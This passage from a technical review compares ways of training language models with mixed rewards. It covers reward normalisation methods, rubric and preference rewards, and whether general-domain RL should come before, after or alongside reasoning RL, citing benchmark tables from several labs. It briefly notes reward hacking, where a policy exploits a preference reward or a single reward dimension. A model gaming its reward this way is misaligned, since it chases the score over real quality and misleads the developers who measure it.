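Whitening makes the rewards approximately uncorrelated, but it may do less than this suggests. For two rewards with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the total works out as

$$A_{\text{total}} = \frac{A_1 + A_2}{\sqrt{1 + \rho}}$$

This changes how much the task counts relative to the other tasks in the batch, but not which response scores highest. Three of LongCat-Flash's four tasks have only two rewards, so whitening can change the balance between them only to the extent that their variances differ. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which proposes another correction for correlated rewards, acknowledges that its method can reduce to a common scale factor when applied after GDPO.

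Whitening matters more on writing prompts, which have three rewards. Suppose the rubric and preference scores have a correlation of 0.6, length is unrelated to both, and all three have equal variance. The weights are then 0.79, 0.79 and 1, so whitening increases the influence of brevity relative to quality. Whether this happened in LongCat-Flash depends on the actual correlations, but Meituan charts only their average size.

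Bai and colleagues show that RDPO scores higher than GDPO throughout training on a measure they call effective information efficiency. That measure rises when the rewards have equal weight and low correlation, which RDPO is designed to produce, so the result shows that the arithmetic works as intended but doesn't show that the responses are better.

### Results on two models

Meituan first compared the methods on a smaller model from the same family. Only this comparison includes GDPO:

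| Benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | GDPO | RDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 12.9 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 30.1 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 21.5 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.6 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 85.4 |

RDPO's five-point lead over GDPO on IFEval is the best evidence for the method, because a program can check those instructions, though IFEval is also close to what Meituan rewarded in training. Creative writing got worse with every method, and RDPO did worst. Either of RDPO's two changes alone gave a better creative-writing score than GDPO (27.5 with the new normalisation, 25.2 with whitening), but both together gave a worse one. Bai and colleagues don't explain this. Chance may have played a part, since the report describes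 no repeated training runs.

Meituan nevertheless applied the full method to LongCat-Flash, this time with only GRPO for comparison:

| Benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | RDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| GuideBench (following guidelines) | 87.8 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| WritingBench | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
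| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 49.4 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 66.4 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

The largest gains were on open requests. The score on hard prompts rose by 26.7 points, compared with 16.4 for GRPO alone, and creative writing improved this time instead of declining. Mathematics, science and programming scores stayed roughly the same, which is a good result for a run that mixed all four kinds of task. However, GRPO alone also lowered these scores very little, apart from a 3.7-point drop on HumanEval+.

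The evidence for the writing gains has a common weakness, since Meituan doesn't name the judge for the judged benchmarks or report any human ratings. Meituan also reports no LongCat-Flash run with GDPO, so RDPO's lead over GRPO could come entirely from normalising the rewards separately, which GDPO already does. It didn't test the effect of removing the gates either. The evidence for RDPO appears to come only from Meituan, and the results for the two models conflict on creative writing.

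### Rubrics, an overall mark and programmed checks

A developer can also avoid some of the scale problem by designing the scores to be comparable from the start. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with three scores between 0 and 1. Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model extracts any exact requirements, such as length or forbidden words, and writes short programs to check them. During training, the programs run these checks, while a judge marks each rubric criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately gives the whole response a mark out of ten.

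With $s_r$ for the rubric, $s_g$ for the overall mark and $s_c$ for the share of programmed checks passed, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

If a prompt has no exact requirements, $s_c$ is omitted and the denominator becomes $1 + \alpha$. The team lowers $\alpha$ steadily during training because it expects an overall impression to be most useful early on.

This is a weighted average without a gate. With $\alpha = 1$, a response loses a third of the available reward if it fails the only programmed check, but only a twelfth if it fails one of four, which better prose can easily make up. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't resolve serious disagreement between the scores.

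They tested the parts by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards, keeping the prompts and the amount of training fixed:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork scalar reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall mark only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and programmed checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

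The programmed checks made the clearest difference on explicit instructions, as one would expect. For writing, the Skywork model did about as well as the rubric and overall mark together, but it slightly lowered the IFEval score. Viswanathan and colleagues had found the same trade-off with a different policy and training method, which makes it one of the better-supported findings about mixed rewards.

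The full reward also improved three other policies. Qwen3-4B gained 20.4 points on Creative Writing v3 and GLM-4.7-Flash gained 19.5 on Arena-Hard; models judge the answers on both benchmarks. Training lasted about 800 steps and included no prompts aimed at mathematics or science, yet Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores in those areas barely changed, moving from 80.7 to 81.3 on AIME 2024 and from 62.8 to 62.1 on GPQA-Diamond. None of these runs divided by the standard deviation. The complete failure NVIDIA saw without that step therefore doesn't always occur, at least when the scores share a scale.

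### The case against a single preference score

Weng and colleagues still use one overall score for general quality. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a scalar reward model is unsuitable for judging general quality because helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style can conflict, and a single learned score hides the trade-offs. A policy trained on that score will optimize whichever quality affects it most and neglect the rest.

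Their method, GPRL, uses a preference model that compares responses along several learned dimensions. In each dimension, a response is a point on a plane, and the comparison of responses $a$ and $b$ is

$$s(a, b) = a_2 b_1 - a_1 b_2$$

The result depends on the angle between the points when they are the same distance from the centre. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle can therefore beat one another in turn, like rock, paper and scissors. People's preferences sometimes form such loops, which no scalar score can represent.

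GPRL scores each response against the rest of its group in each dimension, normalises the dimensions separately and adds them with weights that depend on the prompt. GDPO uses the same arithmetic, but on rewards that a developer chose instead of dimensions that the model learned from comparisons. If the differences between responses start to concentrate in one dimension, GPRL lowers that dimension's weight and holds the policy closer to its reference copy.

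Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPRL and with GRPO on a scalar reward model, using the same preference data for both reward models. GPRL's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO, and its responses were shorter. With only one dimension, GPRL's win rate fell to 44.2%, so most of the gain came from having three. Normalising all dimensions together lowered the win rate by about four points and made responses longer. The safeguard against drift added 3.7 points after three passes through the data and 8.7 after five, suggesting it matters most in long runs.

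These are large effects, but the main comparison uses one policy, one source of preference data and an automated judge. On Arena-Hard v2, where all the methods scored very low, the gap was only 0.5 (1.3 against 0.8).

The theoretical argument is also narrow. The paper proves that GPRL favours a balanced response over one that exploits a single dimension, provided that the weighted losses in the other dimensions exceed the gain in that one. A scalar score could meet the same condition if it weighted the qualities properly. GPRL also produces one number per response, since the update needs one. The experiments support keeping the qualities separate until after normalisation. They don't include a correctness reward, so they don't show how GPRL would handle an appealing answer that is factually wrong.

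## Why reports put this stage last, and why some do not

Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing in a single run. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu put general-domain RL at or near the end of training for R1, Qwen3 and GLM-5. Their reports explain the purpose of the stage more fully than its late position. Four arguments could justify that position. DeepSeek states one and nearly states another, and readers can infer the other two from the results.

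### Four arguments for a late stage

DeepSeek argues that a policy can exploit a preference reward more easily than a rule, so it limited R1's preference training to 400 steps. That explains why the stage is short, but a short stage could also come at the start of RL. The case for putting it last depends on assuming that later training would erase what the stage taught, and DeepSeek reports no run that tests this.

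A second argument is that reasoning RL harms style and instruction following, so a later stage has to repair them. DeepSeek comes close to stating this, since it designed R1's training partly to fix the unreadable, mixed-language reasoning of R1-Zero. But during reasoning RL, R1 got worse on one test of open requests and better on another. A developer can also prevent such damage during reasoning RL, as DeepSeek did by rewarding R1 for staying in one language.

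The third argument, an inference from Qwen3's results, is that format and mode switching have to work in the model that users receive. General RL made Qwen3-32B much more reliable at obeying the mode flags, and further training on other tasks might have undone some of that. Qwen3 also couldn't practise switching earlier, because it had only one mode until the SFT round after reasoning RL. But a program can check format and mode, so a developer can reward them at every stage. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep rule-based format rewards until the end, but not to delay preference rewards until then.

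Finally, a model that has learned to reason might be a better judge. DeepSeek claims that V4's reasoning ability carries over into its judgements, and Moonshot claims something similar for Kimi K2, but neither uses the claim to argue for a late general stage. The claim supports that order only when the policy judges its own responses. R1 and Qwen3 had separate reward models, which a developer can train at any time.

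Reasoning skill doesn't help every kind of judge. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried Qwen3-14B as the starting point for a scalar reward model. It scored 91.7 on RewardBench in non-thinking mode but only 46.4 in thinking mode. The older Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, scored 93.2. The low score probably reflects a poor fit between the thinking mode and the training data, as the team also suspected. A judge that writes out its reasoning could still benefit from reasoning RL.

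### Preference training first in Nemotron-Cascade

NVIDIA put preference training before reasoning RL. It gave Alibaba's pretrained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters two rounds of SFT, then ran five RL stages: preference rewards, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. Wang and colleagues say preference training comes first because it reduces "verbosity and repetition", which improves reasoning when the response length is limited. They also move from general to specialised domains so that generic behaviour does not overwrite specialised skills.

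A scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters supplied the preference reward and normally scored only the final answer. The stage lasted about 800 steps, twice as long as R1's preference phase. NVIDIA left out prompts on mathematics and competitive programming because it considered the reward model less reliable there than a rule or a test suite. When NVIDIA had included the mathematics prompts, performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%.

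The team tested the models after every stage. These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering:

| Benchmark | SFT | Preference RL | Instruction RL | Mathematics RL | Programming RL | Software RL (final) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArenaHard (open requests) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
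| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

Preference RL produced 10.6 points of the model's 14.7-point gain on LiveCodeBench, although its prompts included no programming problems. The model also kept most of its gain on open requests through the later stages. Its ArenaHard score fell by 3.6 points during instruction RL but by only 0.5 over the next three stages. Reasoning RL therefore did not erase the gains from preference RL in this model, which weakens the assumption that preference training must come last for its effects to persist.

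Preference RL lowered the model's IFEval score by 20.8 points. The team attributes this partly to the reward model, because what it rewards can conflict with strict constraints. Instruction RL more than made up the loss with a reward gated by rules. A response that broke the constraints got 0, and one that met them got 1 plus a preference score between 0 and 1.

It is less certain that human preferences produced the reasoning gains. NVIDIA capped responses at 12,000 tokens during preference RL, and the reward model usually gave unfinished responses low scores. The stage therefore taught the model to finish sooner, and a length limit with some other reward might have done the same. In a further experiment on an older 7-billion-parameter model, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with the 72-billion-parameter one raised AIME 2025 accuracy by around 3%, so the quality of the preference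 reward seems to matter for mathematics. On programming benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%, which is consistent with shorter responses producing most of the gains there.

In an early study, NVIDIA followed the usual order, running mathematics and programming RL first and preference RL afterwards. It later found that starting mathematics RL from a preference-trained model was "highly beneficial", citing a higher starting score and fewer training steps. These reasons concern efficiency and don't establish that the finished model is better. In its account of mathematics RL, NVIDIA gives no scores for the reverse order. It reports that the same mathematics recipe brought five different 8-billion-parameter checkpoints to around 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps, so the starting point may affect the speed of training more than the result.

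### General tasks in the same run

The Allen Institute for AI mixed the domains instead. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training its reasoning models with SFT, then DPO on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally one RL run covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. The paper's reason for mixing is that it "can prevent over-optimization". In its experiments, mixing lowered the training reward but not benchmark scores, as one would expect if some of the extra reward in narrower training came from fitting the reward too closely.

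This is another answer to DeepSeek's worry about preference rewards, since a mixed run can last longer if the other tasks restrain the policy. But Olmo 3 does some of its preference training before RL, in a DPO stage that Ettinger and colleagues say "primes the model for effective reinforcement learning". NVIDIA says much the same of its preference stage.

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1 on AIME 2025 and 93.8 on IFEval in the institute's tests, against 70.9 and 86.5 for Qwen3-32B. On AlpacaEval it scored 69.1 to Qwen3's 75.6. A mixed run can evidently produce a model that reasons and follows instructions well. But the two models differ in pretraining and almost everything after it, so the scores don't show which training order is better.

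*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) also describes mixing reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks within every RL stage. It reports that training on one domain after another causes "negative transfer", in which gains in a new domain erode earlier ones. The mixture still changes over time, with reasoning and general tasks dominating the early stages and agent and coding tasks taking a larger share later.

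The main systems compare as follows. "Not argued" means that the developer describes the stage's purpose without defending its position.

| System | Place of general-domain RL | Sources of reward | Reason given for the place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last 400 steps, mixed with reasoning | Rules, two reward models | Longer preference training may bring reward hacking |
| Qwen3 flagships | Last | Rules, judge with reference answer, scalar reward model | Not argued |
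| GLM-4.5 | Last | Rules, human-preference reward model, model judges | Not argued |
| GLM-5 | After reasoning and agentic RL, before a final distillation | Rules, scalar and generative reward models | Not argued |
| Kimi K2 | Joint with checkable tasks | Rules, tests, self-critique | Checkable tasks keep improving the critic |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Merged with reasoning and agent tasks | Rules, generative reward model with rubrics | Balances domains and avoids forgetting |
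| DeepSeek-V4 | Inside separate specialists, then distillation | Rules, policy as its own judge | Distillation avoids the losses of mixed RL |
| LongCat-Flash | One run with four kinds of task | Rules, rubrics, preference and length scores | Not argued |
| Nemotron-Cascade | First | Scalar reward model | Shorter, cleaner responses help later reasoning |
| Olmo 3 Think | One mixed run after SFT and DPO | Verifiable rewards, plus others for open chat | Mixing can prevent over-optimisation |

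### Studies that swap the order

Two studies from 2026 come close to a fair test of training order by training the same model on the same two tasks in both orders. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems with a correctness reward and real chat prompts with a scalar reward model from the Skywork family. The runs in each order made two passes through each task's data. A third run mixed the tasks half and half for the same total number of steps.

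Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Where and What to Reward?*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 prompts per stage. Their mixed run apparently had only half as much training as the two-stage runs. The scores below can be compared only within one model, because Cai's team averages three benchmarks for each skill, while the figures from Yin's team are for MATH500 (500 competition problems) and AlpacaEval.

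| Model | Training | Mathematics | Open requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Cai) | Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| | Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| | Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Cai) | Mathematics, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| | Chat, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| | Mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Yin) | Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 |
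| | Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 52.2 |
| | Mixed | 81.0 | 46.5 |

The better order depends on the model. Training on chat first gave slightly better results for both skills on Qwen-2.5-7B, but much worse chat results on Llama-3.1-8B. The chat average can be negative because one of its three benchmarks runs from −100 to 100, but the other two scores fell as well. The Llama result is the best evidence in any of these studies for putting the general stage late. Cai and colleagues still recommend training on chat first, based on their analysis of the Qwen runs.

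Their explanation concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model that starts chat training with low entropy produces fewer kinds of response, so it has less to learn from. Qwen trained on chat alone reached a chat score of 47.9, compared with 38.3 when mathematics came first. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern on AlpacaEval, where chat training reached 61.2 from the base model and 48.8 after mathematics. On Arena-Hard, though, the two scores were about equal (79.4 and 80.3), so I wouldn't treat the effect as general.

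The benefit of training on chat first also depends on the amount of training. When Cai's team doubled both stages for Qwen, the model trained on chat and then mathematics got slightly worse at both skills (60.0 and 40.3). When they added instruction following as a third stage, the model trained on mathematics, then chat, then instructions scored 0.9 on mathematics, which looks like a broken run rather than ordinary forgetting. Mixing all three tasks gave a better overall average than either sequence tested.

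Yin's results also support NVIDIA's claim that preference training can help reasoning. Chat training alone, with a reward model that never saw a reference answer, raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 79.2, close to the 79.8 reached with mathematics training. An error analysis found that the model made fewer reasoning mistakes and was not only formatting its answers better. Mathematics training scored slightly higher on the harder AIME problems, at 14.3 to 11.7.

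Some of the differences between training orders are small. The 2.8-point gap on MATH500 is 14 problems out of 500, and neither study's tables show how much results vary between repeated training runs. Both studies used small models with short responses, at most 4,096 tokens in one and 3,072 in the other. R1 and Qwen3 reason for much longer, and NVIDIA's main reason for training on preferences first is that it shortens long reasoning.

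Other work complicates the choice between mixing domains and training on them in sequence. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of four domains and found that it did worse than four models each trained on one domain. This counts against naive mixing, but it doesn't favour a sequence, because the separate runs produce four different models. The result fits DeepSeek's decision to train specialists for V4 and merge them by distillation. *When Domains Interact* (2026) tried all six orders of three reasoning domains and found that mathematics before science consistently beat the reverse, so order can matter even when every answer is checkable.

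### What before-and-after scores leave out

Most reports measure the model before and after its general stage. These scores show how the stage affected a model that had already gone through reasoning RL, but not what it would have done earlier. In Yin's runs, the model trained on chat and then mathematics finished with a higher AlpacaEval score (52.2) than the model trained in the reverse order (48.8). Comparing scores before and after the last stage would instead favor putting chat last, because chat training after mathematics raised the score from 29.9 to 48.8, while mathematics training after chat lowered it from 61.2 to 52.2.

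The same problem affects the stage scores for Qwen3-32B and those from NVIDIA. Both developers could truthfully say that their general stage improved responses to open-ended requests, but one ran it last and the other ran it first. Neither set of scores includes a run with the stage in the other position.

A decisive comparison would start every run from one SFT checkpoint that already has both modes and can reason at length. It would keep the prompts, reward models and total number of generated tokens the same, and vary only whether general-domain RL comes first, comes last or is mixed in throughout. R1 and Qwen3 have a large SFT round between their RL stages, so the comparison would need to leave that round out of every run or test its effect separately. Each order would also need its own tuning, because a learning rate or length limit chosen for one could work poorly for another.

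Another training run could replace the preference reward with a simple length limit. If reasoning improved as much as it did at NVIDIA, that would support teaching brevity first rather than preferences.

The results should include both automated tests of instruction following, mathematics and code, and blind human ratings of everyday answers. Each order should also be run several times. If scores vary by about one point between identical runs, even three runs per order leave a standard error of about 0.8 points on the difference between two orders, so a one-point advantage could easily be chance.

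Testing three orders with three runs each would take nine full training runs, before any tuning. Olmo 3 would be a practical starting point because the Allen Institute has released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. Post-training its 32-billion-parameter model took about nine days, so a first attempt would probably use the 7-billion-parameter version.
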